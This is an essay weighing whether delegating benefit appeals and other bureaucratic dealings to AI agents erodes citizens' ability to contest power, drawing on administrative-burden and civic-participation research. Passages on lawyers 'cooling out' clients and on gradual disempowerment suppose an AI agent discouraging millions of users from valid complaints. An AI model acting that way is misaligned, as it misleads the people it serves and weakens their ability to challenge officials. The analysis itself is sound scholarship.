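# Does delegating bureaucratic dealings to AI agents erode citizens' ability to contest power?

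## What is delegated to an AI agent and what could be lost

Citizens deal with public bodies mostly through paperwork. They apply for benefits, file tax returns, renew licences, answer official letters, and complain or appeal when a decision goes against them. Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, many have begun to hand parts of this work to AI systems. An AI agent is a language-model system that can use tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, and take steps with some autonomy. Delegation means letting an agent deal with an institution on a person's behalf, whether for one letter or a whole case.

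Delegating bureaucratic dealings to AI agents could weaken contestation, which means challenging a decision, a rule or the people who made it, alone or with others. A right of appeal restrains officials only if people can use it, and people who never read a refusal letter or write their own complaint may forget how, or never learn. But many people already can't use this right because they give up on the forms and deadlines, and an agent might help them get through. No study has yet measured which effect is larger.

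### From the letter to the appeal

A warehouse worker with a damaged spine might apply for a disability benefit and be refused. The stages and deadlines differ from country to country, but the work is much the same.

She first has to find out from the letter what the agency decided, on which facts and under which rule, and how long she has to respond. Administrative law in most democracies obliges officials to give reasons for consequential decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) ties that duty to contestation, since reasons make a meaningful challenge possible. An agent can put the letter into plain language in seconds. If she also uploads her application, it can compare the two and point out, for example, that the assessor never mentioned the surgeon's report.

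Then she has to decide whether to contest the refusal. That depends on her odds of winning, the money involved, how much more of the process she can take, and whether she thinks the refusal was wrong. The agent can check her details against the eligibility rules and estimate the odds. The rest is for her to judge, though in practice she may simply follow a confident estimate.

If she goes ahead, she needs evidence. *Designing for delegation*, by Ad Hoc, a company that designs digital services for government, gives a similar example, in which a disability claimant collects documents from several healthcare providers, works out which forms apply, carries information between agencies and answers follow-up requests on time. An agent with access to her email and files could list what is missing, write to the clinics and attach what they send back.

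Next, she has to write the challenge. The hard part is usually connecting a fact about her body (she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes) to a criterion in the rules and explaining why the assessor got it wrong. An agent can write the letter in about a minute, with the right criterion and tone, and she can send it without having made the connection herself.

A citizen who files paperwork with a public office has to log in to the portal, upload the documents, note the next deadline and chase the office when nothing happens. An AI agent that can operate a browser could do all of this tedious work and consult her only when it needs a decision.

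The process may end in a hearing, where a panel asks how far she can walk and why she gave a different distance on the form. Digital agents cannot attend in-person appointments (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*). An agent can rehearse the questions with her beforehand, but she has to answer them herself at the hearing, with whatever understanding of her case she has after the previous months.

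### The costs an agent takes over

Scholars of public administration call this toil administrative burden, meaning the costs a person bears in dealing with the state. In 2015, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided these costs into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, the proofs of eligibility and the meetings at public offices. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* describes how AI Studio, a UK government team that explores agents, uses the three costs as prompts for new features.

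Schmitz and colleagues matched each cost to the agent capabilities that might lower it. Applied to the disability case, their mapping looks like this:

| Cost | In the disability case | Agent capability that could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Understanding the refusal and the rules behind it | Summarising long regulations in plain language |
| Learning | Not knowing whether she qualifies, or what else she could claim | Checking her data against entitlement rules; scanning for other benefits |
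| Compliance | Writing the challenge and filling in forms | Drafting text that fits her circumstances |
| Compliance | Finding her way around the agency's portal | Operating websites through a browser |
| Compliance | Assembling medical evidence and meeting deadlines | Retrieving, formatting and attaching files; tracking dates and sending replies |
| Psychological | Explaining the case afresh to every official | Keeping the full history of the case in memory |
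| Psychological | Uncertainty about progress, repeated rejections, chasing calls | Checking for updates; handling follow-ups by email or synthetic voice |

These are capabilities, and that paper does not measure how much they reduce the burden on citizens. But there is precedent for thinking that a lighter burden leads more people to participate. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that increased reports from residents by 33%.

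Some bureaucratic tasks teach a person more than others. A claimant who spends an afternoon scanning and uploading medical records learns little worth keeping, but if she spends it working out why the agency refused her, she learns how the benefit works and will need less time at the next reassessment. An agent that does the scanning spares her drudgery, while one that works out the reasons for the refusal may also keep her from learning how the benefit works. This loss affects only people who would have persisted. Webb, drawing on a 2024 literature review by Halling and Baekgaard, stresses that burdens fall harder on people with fewer resources, and a claimant who would have thrown the refusal letter away learns no less when software reads it for her.

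It is unclear whether delegating to an agent would reduce the loss of autonomy, one of the psychological costs of bureaucracy. People resent bureaucracy partly because others decide when they must appear and what they must prove. Handing the case to an agent might give a claimant back some control, or it might put one more party between her and her own affairs. Webb asks how to design an agent specifically to relieve this loss of autonomy, but leaves the question open.

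### Degrees of delegation

A claimant can delegate some or all of this work to the agent. At a minimum, the agent explains the letter and she does everything else. It can also draft text for her to edit and send, or complete the portal's forms and submit them once she approves. At most, it runs the case alone, watching for letters, lodging the appeal, answering queries and reporting the result.

Ad Hoc's mock-up shows how the choice might look to a user. An agent renewing a business licence finds that the owner's address has changed. The owner can have the agent stop and leave the update to her, have it make the update after she confirms, or let it make the update and finish the renewal without asking. Under a plan from June 2026, Estonia intends to formalise such limits. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*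 (2026), a person should be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit. Otherwise people may have to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data.

An agent's level of permission is an imperfect guide to how much thinking the person does. A claimant who approves a filing without reading it has let the agent run the case. One who argues with a draft for an hour and makes the agent justify each paragraph may learn more than if she had copied a template from a charity's website. Rystrøm and colleagues relate that researchers who study AI inside government sort systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. Those categories were meant for officials, but they apply equally well to citizens, who are more likely to lose something of value by delegating judgement than by delegating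 typing.

### Three abilities, with the assistant and without it

The ability to contest power includes at least three abilities. The first is understanding a decision, which means knowing what officials decided and why, and judging whether their reasons hold up. The second is navigating a procedure, which means knowing the right form, office and date. The third is challenging a decision or the rule behind it, which means arguing that it is wrong and pressing the point with someone who can change it. A person may have each of these abilities with an AI agent's help (assisted ability) or without it (unaided ability).

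Delegation could change these in different directions. Understanding might improve in both versions, because a reader can remember a clear explanation better than an official letter. But it might barely change if she skips to the line that recommends an appeal.

Delegation probably affects assisted and unaided navigation differently. Assisted ability should rise a good deal, since procedure is what software handles most easily. Unaided ability may fade or never form, because nobody memorises a portal that an agent operates. How much of a loss that is is debatable, since knowledge of one agency's website goes out of date quickly. But citizens will sometimes have to manage without the assistant because the subscription has lapsed, an official is on the phone wanting an answer, or the agency has blocked automated visitors from its site. Schmitz and colleagues list such blocking as an obvious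 countermeasure to AI-driven demand.

An agent that wins the warehouse worker's appeal gets her the money but leaves the rule behind the refusal in place for the next claimant. To challenge the rule, she would have to notice that her refusal was one of many, find the others, and interest a councillor, a journalist or a court. That draws on civic skills, the practical abilities, such as writing letters and speaking at meetings, that make political action easier. An agent could help with this too if she asked, but she has less reason to ask if she never saw the reasoning behind her refusal.

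The abilities also depend on each other. A citizen who understands nothing of an official letter without help can't tell when the agent has misread it, so the agent's accuracy limits what she can do with its help.

The same person could therefore become better at overturning decisions with help and worse at questioning rules without it. Whether she gains from delegating also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have given up, almost any delegation that leads to an appeal is a gain. But she may lose something by delegating an appeal she would have put together herself or with a patient adviser at a charity.

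### How far delegation has gone

The best-known estimate of use is that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini assistant concern dealings with government. Schmitz and colleagues report this figure from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which classified 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 across the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and its programming interface. That 1% is substantial given the app's 900 million monthly users and how little time people spend on such business. In the United States, government services and civic obligations have a share of non-work AI conversations almost twenty times their share of people's time. Around half of the conversations about government happen outside office hours. The study records what people asked for, but Iscenko and colleagues say they cannot tell whether anyone got what they wanted.

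Google later published a breakdown of government and civic use in Armstrong (2026), *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*. Licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40.1%, civic obligations and participation 26%, finding agencies and regulations 16.5%, and social services 15.4%. These categories don't separate contesting a decision from complying with it, so questions about how to pay a fine and how to fight it may well be counted together.

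Public chat logs give a second estimate of similar size. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets. In the largest, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release, 3.3% of conversations were broadly political and 18.7% of those concerned government services, or about 0.6% of all conversations in that dataset. The full share of official business is somewhat higher, because Zu counts courts and immigration separately. The people in these datasets are not a representative sample of any population.

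Zu is more useful for showing what people want done. Across the three datasets, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for writing or editing, and 11.8% for work on an existing document, such as a summary or a translation. Human coders and the classifying model agreed on these purposes only 64% of the time, so the individual percentages are approximate. Still, nearly all of these requests fall within the two lightest degrees of delegation.

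Evidence from public services that receive requests suggests the same. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders blamed AI for a surge in requests to a public service ("agentic flooding", where the surge strains the service). In 87% of them, the surge came from easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and in almost all cases people handled the rest of the process by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident". However, autonomous filing could be more common than the dataset shows because, as the paper notes, officials can recognise AI in a rambling legal brief, whereas a structured form looks the same whoever filled it in.

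Governments have also built their own assistants, most of which explain rules and procedures. The United Kingdom's GOV.UK Chat runs on the same language model as Anthropic's Claude. After pilots with more than 10,000 users, it opened quietly in the government's mobile app in March 2026 and launched officially in May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that about 7,800 people had asked it 15,000 questions by then. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). The assistant answers from published guidance, "does not attempt to provide advice" and filters out personal information. The warehouse worker could ask it how appeals work, but it wouldn't help with her own letter.

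More active versions are planned. HTN (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic of an agent meant to guide people through government processes step by step, and The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* adds that it will begin with jobseekers. According to the UK government's roadmap page *GOV.UK app*, GOV.UK Chat will also offer "agentic answers" by March 2027. The page describes these as fuller and faster answers, with room to add capabilities later.

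Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of chatbots that sends a question to the responsible institution, so the user does not need to know which one that is. It operated in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, since updated). *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a modest role for Bürokratt, which finds information and passes the person to a member of staff when it cannot help. The authority has a separate project to prepare the rules and technology for autonomous assistants.

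Ukraine has gone furthest in letting a state assistant act. Diia.AI, which opened on the government's portal in September 2025, issues income certificates inside the chat. At first people mostly used it to ask questions. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 it had more than 200,000 users but had delivered only about 6,000 certificates. In May the ministry brought it to the Diia mobile app. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* reports that, by the ministry's count, 3 million people used the mobile agent within a month to generate records and pay fines. At launch, the mobile version let people obtain residence records for adults and children and pay traffic fines, but not dispute them.

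## The arguments for and against erosion

Few people have yet handed an AI agent a whole dispute with the state, so the case that delegation erodes contestation rests mainly on argument. It has three premises:

1. Contesting an official decision takes skill and attention.
2. People acquire both through practice.
3. Delegation removes the practice.

If all three are true, people who delegate will gradually become worse at contesting decisions on their own. To conclude that they have lost power, we must also assume that unaided ability still matters when agents are good.

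In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) defends that extra step. Yao imagines an AI that performs every task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which goals people should pursue, and asks what people would still have to learn. Yao argues that they would still need to be able to set goals, ask for reasons, contest decisions and refuse a system that harms them, and would need shared practices in which to learn these things. Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". It would be hard to spot because the paperwork improves while it happens, and the loss becomes apparent only when someone has to explain or challenge a result. Each successful delegation can also take away a chance to learn how to supervise the next one. The argument is conceptual, and Yao does not try to measure how much anyone forgets.

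### Whether people had the skill to begin with

Few people deny that the warehouse worker needs skill to contest the refusal she received. Critics of the erosion argument object that most people never had this skill, so delegation can't take it from them.

If few citizens contest anything unaided, few have much to lose by delegating to AI agents, and older evidence suggests that few do. Pateman (1970) reports in *Participation and Democratic Theory* that post-war surveys found most citizens, especially poorer ones, had little interest in politics. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) write in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, and that most people drop out early.

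Pateman didn't accept that apathy was natural. She argued that if it were a matter of character, it would be about equally common in every class. Because it is more common among the poor, she suspected that institutions produce it. On that view, more people could have had the skill, and an agent that spares them from developing it makes the lack permanent. But this argument better supports giving people more say than leaving them to handle forms without help.

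The few who do have the skill may also matter more than their number suggests, since one stubborn appellant can expose a mistake that affects thousands of people who never complained. Yao accepts that a citizen need not master every administrative rule, as long as enough people can still explain and challenge decisions, including caseworkers, lawyers, community groups and those affected. The concern is then whether the helpers can keep doing this. A charity adviser who sees fifty similar refusals may notice a pattern that fifty claimants, each consulting a private assistant, might miss. If claimants stop coming, the adviser may also lose practice.

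### What paperwork teaches

The idea that people learn citizenship by doing it goes back at least to Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill contrasted an active character, which struggles against evils, with a passive one, which endures them, and thought that the form of government encourages one or the other. He thought even a good despot does damage, because he manages people's business for them and does it better than they would. A very competent AI agent has something in common with that despot, though its user can dismiss it. Mill's remedy was to give ordinary people public work, such as jury service and parish offices, which he called a "school of public spirit" for shopkeepers and clerks who otherwise thought only about their own affairs.

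Pateman built on Mill and Rousseau. She held that the main function of participation is to educate people, both by building their confidence and by giving them practice in democratic procedures. In her words, "we do learn to participate by participating".

Mill and Pateman support the general claim that political ability grows with use, but they give little reason to think that official paperwork develops it. Neither of them had benefit forms in mind. Mill's juror learns by weighing interests other than his own, which a claimant appealing for her own money doesn't have to do. Mill also thought it discouraging to be shut out of decisions and have to plead with whoever makes them, which is roughly a claimant's position. Pateman wanted people to have an equal share in making decisions, above all at work, but a claimant has no share in the decision about her benefit.

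Felstiner and colleagues observe that a dispute leaves behind attitudes and "learned techniques" that affect how a person handles the next one. They also cite a study of a prepaid legal services plan, in which new members who had consulted a lawyer before were more likely to use the plan. Those members may have had more legal trouble than the rest. But if the earlier consultation did make the difference, they had learned from handing a problem to somebody else. Delegating might therefore teach people that a challenge is possible without teaching them how to make one.

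The best reply to the claim about practice is that burdens discourage more people from speaking up than they teach to do so, and claimants who abandon a form halfway are practising giving up. Mill himself wrote that nothing restrains effort as much as the certainty that it will achieve nothing, and repeated refusals can create that certainty. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that publicly minded agents could fill in forms and pursue entitlements unprompted. It also warns that people without AI agents could be worse off if government agencies design their services around these agents.

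In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) says that depending on AI for political knowledge may shrink the civic competences a society shares, but also that public-sector assistants can reduce administrative burden. Both can be true, because people who used to persist with bureaucratic tasks would lose competence, while those who used to give up would benefit from the help. Which group is larger, and how much the persistent people learned, are empirical questions.

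### What people do instead

Delegation takes away one kind of practice, but it also gives people time. A claimant who saves three evenings on an appeal could spend one of them at a council meeting, where she would learn more of the civic skills Mill and Pateman valued than she would from the appeal. But she could also spend all three watching television, since nothing steers the time she saves towards politics.

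People might also delegate political participation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that agents that know their users' preferences could attend local government proceedings, which affect many people who lack the time or attention to follow them. More views would be heard, though the paper expresses caution about replacing human participation entirely. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that an AI system could produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement worth having. The reply about saved time therefore works only if people still do some of the political participation themselves.

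Another reply is that people have lost skills to new tools and helpers before and still contested power. Writing displaced much of the trained memory that people once relied on for customs and debts, and lawyers took over most of the pleading in court. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, to judge it by her own values or to act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, loses no power. By this test, the warehouse worker can safely forget which page of the portal accepts medical evidence, but forgetting how to tell whether the reasons for a refusal are sound is more serious.

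Sharma and colleagues also searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might come away with distorted beliefs or hand over decisions that depend on personal values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but the study looked at single conversations, which would not show a skill fading over years. It also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If that holds for official business too, user satisfaction is poor evidence that nothing is going wrong.

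Lawyers are a closer precedent than GPS, because they stand between a person and an opponent. Felstiner and colleagues compare two studies of how lawyers treat their clients' goals. In one, by the sociologist Maureen Cain, the client set the objective in 67 of 82 cases and the solicitor translated it into legal language. In the other, by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, consumers brought complaints about shops and products, and lawyers typically "cooled them out" by persuading them that the complaint was trivial or hopeless. Some of those lawyers were reluctant to offend businesses that might become clients. People could still contest power after lawyers arrived, but how well they could do so depended on whom the lawyer needed to please and whether they could afford one. The same questions apply to a company that sells an agent to citizens and other services to the government. A single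 model that serves millions of people could also wrongly discourage them in the same way in every case.

### A standing power, and a state that needs its citizens

All this assumes that the ability to contest power matters mainly when somebody uses it. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. On this view, the ability to contest restrains officials even when nobody uses it, because they know that somebody could.

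In lecture notes, Pettit (2024) describes several checks that Roman citizens had on officials besides elections. They ran the courts, they could appeal to tribunes or popular assemblies against abuse, and they could protest in the forum, often riotously. A tribune was an intermediary, so contesting power through someone else is as old as the republican idea. But citizens who rely on an AI agent to challenge officials might not keep that power. If a company can withdraw the agent or raise its price, or a government agency can block it, the citizen's ability to challenge officials depends on the permission of that company or agency.

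Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more about whether the state has a reason to listen to citizens than about what citizens can do. They argue that states serve people's interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and that officials can use their discretion to soften a bad rule or refuse a bad order. They compare states that rely on AI to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI does most of the work, elections and appeals may continue but matter less. In their extreme scenario, AI systems draft and interpret law that people can't understand or navigate without AI.

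Most of that argument concerns AI inside institutions, but citizens' own delegation could plausibly contribute to the erosion it describes. A baffling form now causes errors, phone calls and angry letters that the agency has to deal with. If agents fill it in without trouble, the agency has less reason to simplify it, and the next version may be longer. Yet Kulveit and colleagues don't conclude that citizens should avoid agents. Their remedies include AI delegates that advocate faithfully for people's interests, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs stay understandable enough for people to navigate the law themselves.

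Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, arguing that AI systems as currently built erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people, and are likely to destroy civic institutions. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that explains a refusal and helps a claimant challenge it, since her appeal subjects the agency to more scrutiny.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever make things worse, and that in its scenario society slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Real societies, Jedlička argues, debate new technologies and organise against them. This is a fair criticism, but organising takes civic skills. If delegation weakens those skills, it also weakens the resistance Jedlička expects, though agents may strengthen that resistance if they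 help people find allies.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

A person contests a decision in stages, and an AI agent could help at one stage and do harm at another. Felstiner and colleagues give the standard account of these stages. In *naming*, a person recognises that an experience has injured her. In *blaming*, she holds someone responsible and believes something could be done about it. In *claiming*, she takes the grievance to whoever she blames and asks for a remedy. If they reject the claim, even in part, there is a dispute.

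Their example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They had a basis for claiming compensation only once they saw their breathing as a problem and held the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that naming matters most, though it is hard to study because researchers can't easily count injuries that nobody has perceived.

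The warehouse worker knows she isn't getting the money, but she may not realise that the agency made a mistake. She may think she doesn't qualify or filled in the form badly, and people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. An agent that summarises the letter as "you do not meet the criteria" would encourage that belief, while one that compares the letter with her medical file could correct it.

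Small claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid help people who already have a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues warned that such reforms could increase inequality if disadvantaged people had already dropped out at the naming or blaming stage. An agent that appeals only when its user asks has the same limitation.

An agent could also keep grievances private. In one case, a woman in Chicago won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Her lawsuit turned a grievance that many women shared into one person's claim. But after she described the search on television, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. If an agent had settled the matter by email, she might never have told anyone.

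### A worked example with invented numbers

The invented numbers below illustrate the effect of an agent at different stages. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. To see an appeal through, each person must notice that the refusal is wrong, know that they can appeal, file, and persist until there is a decision. Noticing covers naming and part of blaming, knowing covers the belief that something can be done, and filing is claiming. Each figure in the table is the share of people who pass a stage, out of those who reach it.

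| Situation | Notice | Know | File | Persist | Sustained appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Agent; people still read their letters | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 324 |
| Agent; people stop reading their letters | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 65 |
| Agent unavailable after skills have faded | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Agent checks every refusal and flags errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 518 |

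Without an agent, 500 of 1,000 affected people notice the mistake, 200 know they can appeal, 100 file and 60 persist. An agent that helps with every step after noticing multiplies the number who persist by 5.4. If people then stop reading their letters and only 100 notice the mistake, nearly all of that gain disappears. People with agents would sustain fewer appeals than people without them only if fewer than about 9% noticed the mistake.

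The 18 appeals in the fourth row assume that people go back to reading their letters once the agent is gone. If they don't, and noticing stays at 0.1, about 4 remain. For the average number of appeals to exceed 60, the agent needs to be available only about 14% of the time if people still read their letters while they have it, but about 90% of the time if they have stopped.

The example also illustrates the warning about inequality. Suppose that half of the 1,000 people notice errors 70% of the time and the other half 30%. Without an agent, the two groups sustain 42 and 18 appeals; with one, they sustain about 227 and 97. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 24 appeals to 130. An agent might narrow the gap again if it helped the weaker group more at the later stages.

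An agent that flags errors on its own changes the first factor and therefore most of the pessimistic result. It would also flag some correct refusals, giving people false hope and wasting the agency's time. The table covers only individual appeals, not challenges to the rule behind the refusals.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect more appeals while people have working agents, so a rise in appeals can't settle the disagreement. A better test is how people manage without the agent. If delegation erodes ability, people who have used an agent for a year or two should understand a refusal letter less well than similar people who handled their own dealings. During an outage, they should also appeal less than people did before agents existed. If the sceptics are right, appeals during an outage should fall back to about the old level, or stay above it because people have learned that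 appeals can work. Researchers would have to assign agents at random or follow the same people over time, since those who choose to delegate may have found letters harder from the start.

Researchers could test whether people notice official mistakes while they still have the agent, by giving them letters that contain a known mistake and counting how many catch it. Proponents of the erosion argument expect regular users to catch it less often, particularly when the agent's summary leaves it out. Opponents expect them to catch it at least as often, because a clear summary is easier to check than an official letter.

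The two sides also disagree about whom delegation affects. Erosion should appear among people who used to manage their own cases, while the gains from lighter burdens should appear among people who used to give up. An average over both groups could hide a loss in one of them.

If the erosion argument is right, individual appeals will rise while fewer people attend meetings, join campaigns or object to the rules themselves. If people spend the time they save on politics, these forms of participation should rise too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, how large a role AI plays in legal processes and whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. It would support their account if rules grew longer and harder to read as agents spread, while campaigns that force agencies to simplify the rules would support Jedlička.

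## Surveys and interviews on what people learn from dealing with the state

Surveys find that Americans develop political skills mostly at work, in associations and at church. This gives little support to the erosion argument's assumption that people get better at contesting power by handling their own official business. People often learn from public offices whether speaking up is worth the trouble, and some clients conclude that it isn't.

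### Where people learn civic skills

Richer and better-educated people take more part in politics than others. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995), whose title refers to socioeconomic status, argues that this is because political activity takes time, money and civic skills. People start acquiring these skills early in life. As adults they develop them in workplaces, organisations, churches and synagogues, which may have nothing to do with politics. In an essay for The American Prospect, the same researchers give the example of organising a school book fair, which isn't political but gives people practice they can use in politics.

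Their evidence comes from a 1990 survey of the United States. They began with a representative sample of more than 15,000 people and interviewed 2,517 of them at length. The questionnaire, which Verba, Schlozman and colleagues (1995) published in *American Citizen Participation Study, 1990*, covered twenty kinds of organisation, from veterans' groups to hobby clubs, and asked whether people attended meetings or had served on the board. To measure skills, the researchers asked people whether, at work, in an organisation or at church, they had recently written a letter, helped to make decisions at a meeting, planned or chaired one, or given a speech.

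People who are active in politics may simply like joining groups, and would sit on committees anyway. Brady and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares, a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect. They found that time, money and skills together had powerful effects on overall political activity, and that voting, donating and volunteering each depended on a different mix of the three.

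Filling in official forms is not among the main sources of skill in this model, partly because the researchers didn't look for skills there. They asked about letters people wrote at work or for a church, but treated a letter to a public official as political participation, the outcome they wanted to explain by skills.

That category included messages about a person's own problems, such as questions about Social Security eligibility or complaints about conditions in a housing project. Among people who contacted officials about basic needs, 71% of the disadvantaged and 29% of the advantaged raised something that directly affected themselves or their families. On average, disadvantaged people sent less than a quarter as many political messages as advantaged people. By this measure, an AI agent that made it easier for people to complain about their own cases would increase political participation,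 regardless of its effect on their skills.

Recipients of means-tested benefits, who have to keep proving that they are poor, are unusually inactive in defending their programmes. The American Prospect essay reports that 2% of welfare recipients and none of the food stamp recipients belonged to an organisation concerned with their programme, compared with 35% of people with veterans' benefits and 24% of those with Social Security. Poverty probably explains part of the gap, and older Americans have a large organisation that recruits them, so the figures don't show that paperwork keeps anyone out of politics. But they make it hard to believe that paperwork turns many people into activists, because if it did, recipients of means-tested benefits should be unusually active.

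On this model, an AI system that writes a clerk's letters and presentations at the office could leave her with fewer civic skills than one that handles her benefit forms. The model is less clear about how people learn these skills. *Learning Civic Leadership* (2012), a study of volunteer leaders in the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, notes that researchers know surprisingly little about which activities build which skills.

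### What clients learn from an agency

Skill is of little use to someone who thinks complaining is pointless or dangerous. In *Lessons of Welfare*, Soss (1999) studied how people come to think this by interviewing about fifty clients of two American programmes: Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash benefit for poor families, and Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people who can no longer work. Clients judged from their own dealings with the programmes whether asserting themselves was wise and whether it achieved anything.

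*Lessons of Welfare* compares families on welfare with disability clients. The families depended on caseworkers with wide discretion, and many concluded that complaining would change nothing and might provoke retaliation. Disability clients dealt with a more distant agency that followed fixed rules, and they more often found it responsive. Both groups took their agency as evidence of how government works in general, and the paper uses these beliefs to help explain who acts politically.

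The warehouse worker with the damaged spine is more like the disability clients. If she appeals and the agency corrects its mistake, she learns that challenging officials can work. If it ignores her for a year, she learns the opposite, and she may be more bitter because she wrote the appeal herself.

Fifty interviews can show how people reason, but not how common the reasoning is. People who go on welfare may also have been less active in politics beforehand. Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, therefore tested the idea on 7,529 parents of three-year-olds in large American cities, a young and fairly poor group. They compared three means-tested programmes that treat people differently:

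- Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced the old family benefit in 1996, puts clients under caseworkers who can direct and punish them.
- Public housing runs mostly on impersonal rules.
- Head Start, a preschool programme, invites parents onto local councils that help to run it.

The table gives odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that people in the programme were less likely to take part than similar people outside it. The comparison controls for income and education, and for factors that political surveys rarely cover, such as drug use, criminal convictions and whether the electricity had been cut off.

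| Programme | Voted in 2000 | Joined in a civic group |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 1.16 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| Public housing | 0.89 (not significant) | 0.94 (not significant) |
| TANF, all states | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| TANF, stricter states | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| TANF, milder states | 0.95 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) |

About 42% of the sample had taken part in a civic group, such as a service club, union or church group, in the previous year. For a person with that average chance, being on TANF in a strict state corresponds to a drop to about 33%, and being in Head Start corresponds to a rise to about 47%.

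The comparison between strict and mild states is the best evidence because everyone compared was poor enough to receive the same benefit. Bruch and colleagues scored each state on work requirements, time limits and penalties, and found lower participation only where these rules were harsh. They add that harsh rules probably drive away the least motivated claimants, which should have made the remaining clients in strict states look more active.

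The survey had no question about how officials had treated people, so the researchers inferred it from each programme's rules. The voting result is also less certain because some of the interviews used to identify TANF recipients took place after the November 2000 election, and some of those people may have gone on welfare after the vote. The question about civic groups largely avoids this problem because it covered the year before the last interview, and the gap there is wider. Quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect*, the sociologist Frances Fox Piven cautions that people "are not just putty shaped by institutions" and also draw on other parts of their lives.

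These results support Pateman's view that people learn to participate by participating, but Head Start parents learn this by sitting on a council. Public housing is the closest of the three to ordinary correspondence with a rule-bound office, and living in it made no detectable difference.

### Who can handle bureaucracy

Someone who is good at politics may still struggle with official forms. Researchers in public administration call the ability to deal with bureaucracy administrative literacy. Döring's *How-to Bureaucracy* (2021) defines it as the capacity to obtain, process and understand the basic information and services that a person needs from public organisations to make appropriate decisions. Döring and Madsen (2022), in *Mitigating Psychological Costs*, treat it as distinct from general education and argue that it can reduce the stress of dealing with the state.

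For *Administrative Capital and Citizens' Responses to Administrative Burden*, Masood and Nisar (2021) interviewed women doctors in Pakistan who were applying for maternity leave. All were highly educated, but they differed in administrative capital (their understanding of bureaucratic rules, processes and behaviour), and this affected how they coped. Some of that knowledge isn't in any rulebook, so people presumably get it from experience or from someone who knows the office. An AI agent trained on published rules may lack it.

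Other people lack mental energy rather than knowledge. Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, point to executive functioning, the mental abilities people use to plan, keep information in mind and resist distraction. Poverty, illness and old age can all impair it, and they are also common reasons for needing a benefit. Those who most need help may therefore be least able to apply for it. Telling such claimants to do their own paperwork for practice would be poor advice, and an agent that tracks deadlines would give them the kind of help they need.

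Not every study finds that bureaucratic burdens are heavier for vulnerable people. In *Do Vulnerable Citizens (Really) Perceive Higher Bureaucracy Costs?*, Vogel, Dahlweg and Hattke used official German survey data on more than 10,000 encounters. Vulnerable people more often felt discriminated against, but they did not report higher learning or compliance costs. German offices may be fairer than others in this respect, or the survey may have missed people who never approached an office.

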